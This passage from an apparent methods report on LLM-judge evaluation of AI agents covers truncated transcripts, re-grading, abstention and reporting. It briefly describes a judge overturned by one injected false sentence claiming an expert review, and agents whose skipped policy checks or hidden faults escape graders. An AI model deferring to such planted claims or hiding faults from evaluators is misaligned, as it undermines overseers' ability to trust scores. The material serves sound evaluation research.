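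One of the annotators was Im, and the other was a product manager at the same company, QueryPie AI, who hadn't helped design the study. Neither saw the evaluators' verdicts while labelling, which removes the most obvious source of bias. But colleagues may share assumptions about what counts as good service, which would raise their agreement without making the labels more accurate. The two also met to settle their disagreements on 62 of the 120 episodes between themselves.

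Im repeated the analysis using only the labels the two had independently agreed on. The main results held for handling the request and for the decision about the database. The ranking of evaluators on policy compliance changed, and Im draws no conclusion about it. Labels from someone outside the company would allow a stronger test, and Im has published the transcripts needed to produce them.

### Defects that a production gate let through

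Agreement rates can hide missed faults, especially when faults are rare or the grader almost never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) instead counted how many known defects an automatic check caught. The check was run on computer-generated test conversations with a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In one batch, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the check had caught two (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, so two copies of it would have agreed on every conversation, but reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

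Many of the missed problems spanned several turns. For example, a customer asks for the total on a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. A grader has to look back at the original proposal to see whether the agent confirmed the right item and price.

But the zero out of 23 resulted mainly from how Zhang and colleagues' system was connected, not from missing evidence. An LLM judge scored each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. The check that could block a release did not use these scores or notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about problems with the cart or the order confirmation. The rubric had no category for such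 problems, so 113 of those notes ended up under brand voice, and none led to a failure.

The notes may also overstate what the judge detected, because nobody checked all of them against human review. The judge wrote notes for 57% of conversations, while two human reviewers who labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. Some of the judge's notes were probably false alarms, though the reviewers also missed defects. They agreed on 72 of the 80 conversations (kappa 0.61), and in seven of the eight disagreements, one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had missed.

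The overlap between two graders' lists can give an estimate of how many defects both missed, but only under the strong assumption that each found defects independently of the other. One annotator flagged 15 conversations, the other flagged 9, and 8 were on both lists. Under that assumption, the estimated total is 15 × 9 / 8, or about 17, so their combined list of 16 is nearly complete. But both annotators worked from the transcripts alone. Neither would have flagged a defect that left no trace there, and the estimate would stay at about 17 however many such defects there were.

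### Giving models the evidence that people had

If people and models disagree partly because they see different evidence, giving them the same evidence should reduce the disagreement. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three law-trained annotators read both opinions in a case before answering 14 questions about the legal philosophy in each, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose. Ten language models answered the same questions, with either both opinions in one prompt or each opinion on its own.

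All ten models agreed more with the annotators when they received both opinions. This suggests that part of the disagreement in the separate condition came from what the models were shown, not from their understanding of the law. It is also a reason not to compare agreement rates from studies that gave models different amounts of material.

The result is weaker evidence that the paired labels are more accurate. A dissent may look more concerned with purpose when read beside a strictly textual majority opinion, and people and models might both exaggerate the contrast. To test this, Zheng and colleagues would have needed people to label some opinions separately as well. The prompts also differed slightly. Only the prompt for separate opinions ended its main instructions by telling the model to choose "unknown" if the evidence was insufficient, which may have discouraged definite answers and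 so lowered agreement. The annotators gave the same answer 69% of the time, with a three-rater kappa of 0.47, so many of the questions had no obvious answer.

### The view as a source of variance

Generalizability theory is a way to measure how much scores depend on the conditions of grading. Older methods combine all measurement error into one term. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that generalizability theory instead divides error among its sources, called facets, such as raters and tasks. A generalizability study estimates how much each facet contributes. A decision study then predicts how reliable the scores would be under other conditions, for example with more raters or more tasks.

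Song and colleagues applied it to 30 students' answers to four Chinese writing tasks, scored by two people and seven language models. Because both the rater and the task varied, they could estimate the effect of each. They found that the human raters were more reliable overall than the models, and that combining human and AI scores improved reliability.

Anand applies the theory to benchmarks that use LLM judges. Each score is the sum of an overall average, effects for the system, the question and the judge, and interactions between them. The system-by-judge interaction measures how far a judge favours some systems over others. Leaving out smaller terms, the error variance in a comparison of systems is:

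error variance = σ²(system × question) / number of questions + σ²(system × judge) / number of judges

Generalizability is the share of variance that reflects real differences between systems:

generalizability = σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + error variance)

Adding questions shrinks only the first error term, so with a single judge, generalizability can't rise above σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)). On the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60 for a pool of nine judges and 0.80 for the six current judges in that pool.

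By the same algebra, if every grader has the same view, the ceiling becomes σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × view)), however many runs and judges the evaluator adds. Suppose real differences between systems have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the view shifts individual systems' scores with a standard deviation of 4 points. The ceiling is then 25 / (25 + 16), or 0.61.

A study that uses only one view can't detect this. Its average score for each system combines the real difference with the view's effect on that system. With enough runs and judges, it would report a system variance of 41 and a generalizability close to 1. Systems A and B from the earlier ranking example, with fault rates of 20% and 30%, show the problem. This time the same judge grades both systems under both views, and trimming hides half of B's faults but none of A's.

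| | Flagged with full transcripts | Flagged with trimmed transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 24% | 24% |
| System B | 31% | 20.5% |

An evaluator who has only the trimmed column sees B 3.5 points below A. B might really be 3.5 points better, or it might be 7 points worse and look 10.5 points better because of the trimming. Both fit the data perfectly, and grading more trimmed transcripts can't show which is true.

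*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) makes the same argument about studies with one judge and one prompt. KR-20, a common reliability statistic, was 0.522 for a judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. It mostly described the set of answers and couldn't isolate the judge's errors.

Zhu also simulated a judge that always gives the same score for a given prompt but changes its scores when the wording changes. Repeating one prompt would give a reliability of exactly 1. Testing three wordings lowered the estimate to 0.87 on average. Estimates from individual simulated studies were imprecise, with most between 0.67 and 0.99.

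Anand's pairwise test found an effect that researchers can detect only by varying the condition. Asking judges which of two answers was better, instead of for a score, raised the ceiling on MT-Bench to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand could measure this because the judges saw every pair in both orders. With one fixed order, the scores could have looked just as reliable, and the advantage would have gone undetected.

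Published variance breakdowns often include judges and prompts but not evidence. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the choice of judge accounted for 8.7% of the variance in scores, the prompting strategy for 1.2%, and the interaction between the two for 5.6%. The prompting strategy had a small effect on average but larger effects that differed between judges. The evidence shown to a judge could likewise matter little on average but a great deal for one system. The published breakdown can't show whether it does, because it has no term for how much evidence the judge received.

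To estimate how the view affects scores, an evaluator has to score the same runs with the same judge under at least two views. Zhu's simulation suggests that two or three views are too few to show much about how scores vary across all possible views. But the evaluator usually only wants to know how a particular trimmed view compares with the full one, and paired scores estimate that difference directly.

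Agreement between scores based on different views of a transcript shows only that the choice of view didn't change the score. If a file that would reveal a fault is missing from both the trimmed and the full transcript, the estimated effect of trimming will be zero and both scores will be wrong.

### People with the judge's view

Comparing a judge with human annotators who received exactly the same evidence tests how well the judge reads that evidence. In *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), two LLM judges decided whether a model's advice fitted a documented social norm in a given country. Three people labelled 65 of the responses using the same information and categories as the judges. Their individual labels matched those of the two judges 85.7% and 86.7% of the time, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73.

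This is good evidence that the judges applied the norm much as a person would, but not that the norm was right. If the source described a country's customs wrongly, people and judges would apply the same mistaken norm and agree. The judges also agreed with each other (94.4%, kappa 0.88, across all responses) more than they agreed with the people. Reporting only the agreement between judges would overstate how closely they matched human judgement.

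Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) made a much larger comparison of this type in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*. For text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, they gave the same texts and written instructions to 13 language models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers. The three students, who were also the researchers, didn't discuss difficult cases or look anything up, because that would have given them information the models lacked. By that standard, the meeting in Im's study gave the annotators an advantage over the judge.

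Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Models disagreed most on the texts that divided the students. Clearer instructions raised agreement among people and between people and models. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error, since the text or the instructions may be ambiguous. They suggest using disagreement between models to choose which texts people should review.

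That suggestion works less well for agents with hidden faults. In these studies, the researchers wanted to classify the text itself, so a grader who had the text usually had the necessary evidence. An agent's reply is only one product of a longer process. Several models reading the reply in the kettle run would probably all pass it, and a system that sent only disputed cases to people would never select it. People who read only the reply would probably pass it too, so a matched comparison would make the reply-only judge look excellent.

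### People with more evidence

Giving human graders the full record tests whether the judge's verdict is still correct given evidence it didn't have. If a judge that sees only the reply agrees with people who read the whole transcript and the policy, on a sample with enough faulty runs, the reply alone is probably adequate evidence for scoring those runs. This agreement is much stronger support for the judge's scores than agreement with people who also read only the reply.

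Poor agreement is harder to interpret because the judge may have lacked evidence, misread it, or applied a different standard. Im could partly separate these causes by giving the judge the policy and the full transcript, close to what the annotators had. GPT-4.1 mini still matched the annotators' labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly in only 61.5% of episodes. Missing evidence therefore wasn't its main problem, although it might be for a better judge.

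Using both kinds of human grading shows how many faults the judge misses because of its limited view and how many because of how it reads what it has. Suppose people with the full record find faults in 40 of 200 runs. Other people, who see only what the judge sees, flag 22 of those 40, and the judge flags 20 of those 22 and none of the other 18. The judge has then missed 20 faulty runs, 18 because of its limited view and two because of its reading. A better prompt could recover at most those two, unless it helped the judge notice clues that people had overlooked. The two groups need to be different people so that nobody grades the shorter version from memory of the full one.

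This comparison depends on the annotators seeing the full record. Im found that the software had also truncated some tool results in the annotators' packets, and regenerated every packet before labelling began. Without that check, annotators and judges might have missed some of the same evidence, which could have raised their agreement.

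## When to keep, adjust, re-grade or discard scores

When graders saw different or truncated evidence, an evaluator can measure how much this affected the scores by re-grading a sample of the runs with all the evidence the criterion requires. The result shows whether to keep the scores, adjust them, re-grade the remaining runs, or discard any scores that can't be repaired. Some of the steps below follow published guidance, and others are inferences from the evidence on hidden faults.

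| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Record exactly what each grader received | Guidelines ask for the judge's model and prompt; recording the view of every run is an inference |
| Ask whether a grader could decide the criterion from that view | Inference, supported by experiments that hide evidence from judges |
| Re-grade a random sample with the full view, stratified by system and length | Published advice to check judges on a stratified human sample; the choice of strata is an inference |
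| Count reversals in both directions | Published advice to report sensitivity and specificity |
| Keep, adjust, re-grade or discard | The correction methods are published; the rule for choosing between them is an inference |

The advice on stratified samples and error rates comes from *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of methods for getting web content into the answers of AI search engines. The survey also recommends hiding the experimental condition from the judge.

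### Two equal agents that look different

Two agents each fail 20% of their runs. A judge flags 90% of the failures when it reads the full transcript and 50% when it reads a truncated one, and it never flags a clean run. The length limit truncates 10% of one agent's transcripts and 50% of the other's, because the second agent is wordier.

| | Terse agent | Wordy agent |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 20% | 20% |
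| Share of runs truncated | 10% | 50% |
| Judge's average sensitivity | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| Reported failure rate | 17.2% | 14.0% |

Truncation alone makes the wordy agent look 3.2 points safer. With 1,000 runs per agent, a gap of this size would be just large enough to be statistically significant.

If the same judge re-grades the truncated runs using their full transcripts, it gives both agents a failure rate of 18%. This removes the false difference between them, but the rate is two points too low because the judge still misses a tenth of failures. An evaluator who only wants to rank the agents could stop there, but estimating the true failure rate also requires a more accurate grader for part of the sample.

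### Recording the view and checking that it is enough

A judge's prompt template doesn't show how much of each transcript the judge received. The evaluator therefore has to store the text and images sent for each run, or enough detail about the cuts to reconstruct that input.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, kept this kind of record when they compared three web-search services used by the same agent. An LLM judge labelled every search result the agent had seen. Of the 6,869 valid labels, 6,519 were based on the search listing alone and 350 on both the listing and the fetched page. Separating the two kinds let the researchers tell which evidence the agent had before it opened a page. The agent answered 25, 25 and 26 questions out of 100 correctly with the three services, but one service's listings contained enough to answer 30 of the questions, compared with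 16 for each of the others.

It is easy to assume that a transcript contains the necessary evidence when it doesn't. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tested this with 64 synthetic cases in which an investigator needs to know, for example, who authorised an agent's action and under which policy. Accepting the records whenever a trace existed overstated what they showed in 75% of the cases. Solozobov deliberately damaged many of the records, so that figure doesn't estimate how often real logs lack the necessary evidence.

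An evaluator can check a score by imagining a run that breaks the rule and asking whether the grader would see anything different. In the reply-only view of the kettle run, the grader would not, so the evaluator can reject the compliance score without re-grading anything. A more expensive judge is unlikely to fix this problem. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) tested three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17. On one benchmark, the best balanced accuracy without the source material was 0.587, where guessing gives 0.5, while the worst with it was 0.775.

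### Re-grading a sample

If the view might be sufficient, the evaluator draws runs at random within each combination of system and length and regrades them with the full view. Most of the sample should be truncated runs, because only those can show the effect of truncation, but a few complete runs are useful as a control. If the judge reverses 3% of its verdicts when it grades the same complete transcript twice, a 3% reversal rate on truncated runs may be just noise.

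The full view should contain everything the criterion requires, but adding other material that looks helpful can make the re-grade worse. In one test by Kumar and colleagues, judges looked for errors in news summaries. Showing them a correct reference summary beside the original article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, probably because many different summaries can be right. Reference answers did help with questions that have a single answer, though even there the benefit isn't certain. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' scores for agents' tool calls with those of a rule-based program. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the program slightly less well when they could see the correct calls, by 1.5 and 3.9 points respectively.

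The sample also has to be large enough. If *n* re-grades produce no reversals, the true reversal rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For example, if the true rate were 3%, 100 re-grades would produce no reversals only about 5% of the time.

| Re-grades without a reversal | Highest plausible reversal rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | About 12% |
| 100 | About 3% |
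| 300 | About 1% |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% |

The limit applies to each group separately. An evaluator who spreads 100 re-grades evenly over two systems and two lengths has 25 in each group, and can rule out only reversal rates above 12% within each group. Even 3% can be a lot when failures are rare. If the judge correctly fails 5% of runs but misses hidden failures in another 3%, it has missed three of every eight failures.

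Reversals from pass to fail and from fail to pass should be counted separately because they can cancel out in the overall pass rate. Whether they cancel depends on how many runs are faulty. Lee and colleagues point out that an imperfect judge's raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high.

For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 10% reports the correct fault rate when 20% of runs are faulty, because it misses faults in 8% of all runs and wrongly flags another 8%. If the developers then cut the true fault rate to 5%, the judge reports 12.5%, so a 15-point improvement looks like 7.5 points. Balanced reversals therefore justify keeping the scores only if the reversals are also rare.

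### Choosing what to do with the scores

| What the re-grades show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Reversals are rare and affect every system about equally | Keep the scores |
| Reversals are common, but the error rates are stable and the sample is large enough to estimate them | Adjust each system's rate |
| The error rates are unstable or uncertain, and the full evidence still exists | Re-grade all the affected runs |
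| The error rates are unstable or uncertain, and the evidence is gone | Report worst-case bounds, or discard the score |

The acceptable reversal rate depends on the size of the difference being claimed. If half of an agent's runs were truncated and 100 re-grades of those runs produced no reversals, the reversal rate among truncated runs could still be as high as about 3%, which could move the agent's overall rate by about 1.5 points. That error is small enough to support a claim that one agent is 10 points better than another, but not a claim that it is one point better.

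Adjustment corrects only the overall rate, so an evaluator has to re-grade runs to find the faulty ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a stratified version of its method for error rates that vary within the evaluation set. An evaluator could apply it with complete and truncated transcripts as separate strata.

An evaluator who pools scores from full and truncated transcripts should show that the same runs get similar scores under both views. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish jointly, call for a rationale and evidence before test developers treat scores from alternate forms of a test as interchangeable. The *Standards* concern tests taken by people, so applying them to graders' views is an inference.

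Scores need more scrutiny if a system will act on them. Kumar and colleagues had a language model revise its own answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the instructions the answers had to follow. The share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. It fell nearly as far when the judge saw the user's request but not the additional constraints. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share to 87%. A score that is good enough for a rough comparison may still be harmful as feedback.

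### Judges that fetch missing evidence

Having people re-grade with the full evidence is slow, so some evaluators give the judge tools to find the evidence itself. You et al. describe this as a loop. The judge starts with the supplied material, chooses a check such as opening a file or querying a database, adds the result to its evidence, and repeats this until it gives a verdict. Because the evidence grows during grading, the evaluator learns only afterwards what the judge saw.

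*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024) introduced the name and tested the idea on three AI systems that write software. Three experts first spent a total of 86.5 hours deciding whether each system had met 365 requirements. For a system called OpenHands, the judge with tools matched the experts' consensus on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for an ordinary LLM judge. The experts considered only 43% of the requirements met, so the ordinary judge did only slightly better than a judge that rejected every requirement, which would have matched them 57% of the time.

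The judge with tools took two hours and cost $31, compared with an estimated $1,297 for the experts. The ordinary judge cost $30 but finished in 11 minutes. Giving the judge a memory of its previous verdicts made it less accurate, because one mistake could lead to others.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison of 516 runs covering web research, file and database work, and office software. Tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, so a stronger model made up for much of the missing evidence on these tasks.

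GPT-5-mini's F1 improved by 31 points on presentation tasks but by only 2 on database tasks, where it reached 67.3. About half of the database runs had succeeded, so a judge that passed every run would have had an F1 of about 67. Allowing more tool calls consistently helped, but more reasoning effort didn't.

A judge can inspect the environment only if it is still in the state the agent left it in. Shi and colleagues rebuilt that state by replaying each agent's recorded actions, and excluded tasks that depended on changing prices or unstable windows. An evaluator of a live system would need to save a snapshot at the end of each run.

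The final state also isn't enough to grade every criterion. In the kettle run, the shop's database would show when the order arrived, but not whether the agent had checked the date. *SCOUT* (2026), a system for checking the safety of computer-use agents, instructs its judge to count a task as successful if the final state meets the requirement, however the agent got there. That rule suits a criterion about results, but it would pass an agent that skipped the date check and happened to refund an eligible order.

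*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of access to evidence help a judge. The researchers' verifier, Sauron, searches both the final state and the transcript. A separate component checks each claim against the original source, and Sauron can base a verdict only on claims that pass. They compared it with four other judges, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on 2,586 criteria that people had labelled in 100 personal-assistant runs. They also planted 637 faults in other runs, each paired with a clean version.

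| Judge | What it can inspect besides the reply | F1 for unmet criteria | Cost for 100 runs | Planted faults flagged | Clean versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $76 | 51% | 68% |
| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 | 52% | 43% |
| Archipelago | State before and after | 0.92 | $2,058 | 58% | 50% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and transcript | 0.52 | $235 | 78% | 42% |
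| Sauron | Final state and transcript | 0.96 | $298 | 97% | 2% |

Gandalf did well on the ordinary runs but could hardly tell planted faults from clean versions, many of which differed from the faulty ones only in the transcript. Agent-as-a-Judge could inspect the same sources as Sauron but did much worse, so access alone wasn't enough. When the researchers gave Autorubric the full transcript, it flagged 84% of the faults and 13% of the clean versions. But it still did badly when an agent's claims conflicted with the final state, because it couldn't check that state.

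Sauron's developers designed the planted-fault test and ran the rival judges mostly on default settings, so Sauron's lead may be smaller elsewhere. At about $3 per run, re-grading a sample of 200 similar runs would cost roughly $600. All but three of Sauron's 65 disagreements with the human labels were about how to interpret the criterion, which a better view of the evidence wouldn't have resolved.

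Judges with tools can also ignore what they find. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one false sentence to a judge's prompt, saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, this overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it. In most reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge found the right evidence, stated the right conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

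For one Claude model, a one-line warning not to rely on earlier reviews reduced these harmful reversals from 18% to 5%, but the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. Brown and colleagues therefore argue for teaching judges to weigh earlier opinions rather than hiding those opinions from them. Hiding the first verdict still makes sense when re-grading a sample to measure the first grader's errors, because a re-grader that defers to that verdict would make the errors look rarer than they are.

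### "Insufficient evidence" as a verdict

A judge that must choose between pass and fail has to guess when the evidence it sees doesn't settle the question. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), which reviews models that score robots from camera images, recommends reporting insufficient evidence separately from a low score. Most of the models that compared pairs of images still reported progress when no camera view showed the task.

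If a judge can only pass or fail a run, doubtful cases get the default verdict. Sauron marks a criterion as unmet if its budget runs out before it reaches a decision. SCOUT's prompt includes a warning that a lack of proof that the agent acted isn't proof of failure. If a judge passes 60 runs, fails 20 and can't decide on another 20, the reported failure rate is 40% if undecided runs count as failures, 20% if they count as passes and 25% if they are left out.

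According to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), describing a judge that may abstain requires both its coverage (the share of cases it decides) and its error rate on those cases. You et al. also recommend reporting coverage alongside accuracy. If another grader takes the undecided cases, the combined error rate matters most.

| | Judge that rarely abstains | Judge that often abstains |
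|---|---|---|
| Runs decided | 95% | 60% |
| Errors among decided runs | 10% | 3% |
| Runs sent for a full-view re-grade | 5% | 40% |
| Errors overall, if re-grades are wrong 2% of the time | 9.6% | 2.6% |

The second judge makes far fewer errors but needs eight times as many re-grades, which an evaluator with a small budget might not be able to afford.

A judge that is allowed to abstain may not use the option well. The fact-checking study cites earlier research in which large models tended to give wrong answers when the context was insufficient, while small models sometimes abstained even when it was sufficient. The models were also often right without enough context because they had memorized the answer. Memorization may help with public facts, but a judge can't tell from memory whether a support agent looked up an order. The evaluator should therefore re-grade some of the decided runs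 as well as the undecided ones.

### Invalid grades and exclusions

Sometimes a judge returns no usable grade, perhaps because its output was cut off or didn't follow the required format. Counting this as a failure would penalize the tested agent for the judge's mistake, so evaluators usually rerun the judge and exclude the run if that doesn't work. If the agent itself crashes or returns nothing, excluding the run would hide the agent's failure.

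Excluding missing scores adds bias if the judge fails more often on some runs than on others. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) audited judges that scored 1,200 responses from an AI dental-hygiene coach on seven measures. One judge left out 0.6% of its scores, but these were spread over 4.4% of the responses, so using only complete cases would drop 4.4% of the responses. The gaps clustered in particular judges and measures and, for another judge, in longer prompts. Repeating the same request didn't help, because the judges were set to give the same output every time.

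*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) has a stronger case for excluding unusable outputs than a low failure rate alone. Fewer than 3% of each judge's outputs were unusable, and the types of failure were about equally common in the conditions being compared. The second point matters more because even a few exclusions can distort the results if they are mostly faulty runs. For example, if 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty and a judge can't grade 30 of those 50, excluding the 30 removes only 3% of all runs but lowers the reported fault rate from 5% to 2.1%.

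Evaluators can investigate why a judge's output was unusable only if they keep its raw text. In the data behind Zhu's study of reliability statistics, 30 of 210 judge outputs were unusable. The published files don't include that text, so other researchers can't tell whether the cause was truncation, formatting or a refusal.

The rule for doubtful runs can also determine which system wins. In the next example, each agent completes 100 runs, and the judge lacks the evidence to decide 12 of one agent's runs and 2 of the other's.

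| Treatment of undecided runs | Agent C: 18 failures, 12 undecided | Agent D: 22 failures, 2 undecided | Lower failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as passes | 18% | 22% | C |
| Exclude | 20.5% | 22.4% | C |
| Count as failures | 30% | 24% | D |

All of these rules are defensible, so an evaluator who chooses one after seeing the results can pick the winner, perhaps without meaning to. Committing to an exclusion rule in advance prevents this. Kumar and colleagues did the same with their predictions, writing down 83 testable ones with pass marks before running the relevant experiments. Only 32 of the 81 they tested met the mark, and they reported all the misses.

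Publishing what was left out also helps, as the translation researchers did with their excluded raters in 2018. Selvam and Ghosh checked 180 of their judge's labels by hand and agreed with 164. They left six unclear cases out of the agreement rate, which gave 94.3%. Because they reported those six, readers can calculate that the rate would be 91.1% if all six counted as disagreements.

### What to report

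Several reporting guidelines for LLM judges appeared in 2026. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators to report the judge's model and prompt, how they tested the judge against independent checks, and how they classified refusals, malformed outputs and parser failures. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist for designing and reviewing such experiments. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets a good example by listing the share of usable outputs for each model, task and prompt, because a high agreement score means little if a model seldom produces a usable answer.

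Public bodies are also working on guidance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft about automated benchmark tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies, released its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), which covers evaluations that a program or language model grades automatically.

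When graders see different evidence, readers also need to know how the differences vary across systems. For the terse and wordy agents, a report could include the following figures.

| | Terse agent | Wordy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runs without a usable grade | 0 | 0 |
| Truncated runs | 100 | 500 |
| Failures first reported | 172 | 140 |
| Truncated runs re-graded in full | 100 | 100 |
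| Changed from pass to fail | 8 | 8 |
| Changed from fail to pass | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated failure rate with full transcripts | 18.0% | 18.0% |

The judge re-graded all of the terse agent's truncated runs but only a fifth of the wordy agent's, so each reversal for the wordy agent counts as five. The wordy agent's eight reversals therefore add an estimated 40 failures to its original 140. Estimating those 40 from a sample adds a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. The evaluator could remove that margin by re-grading the other 400 truncated runs.
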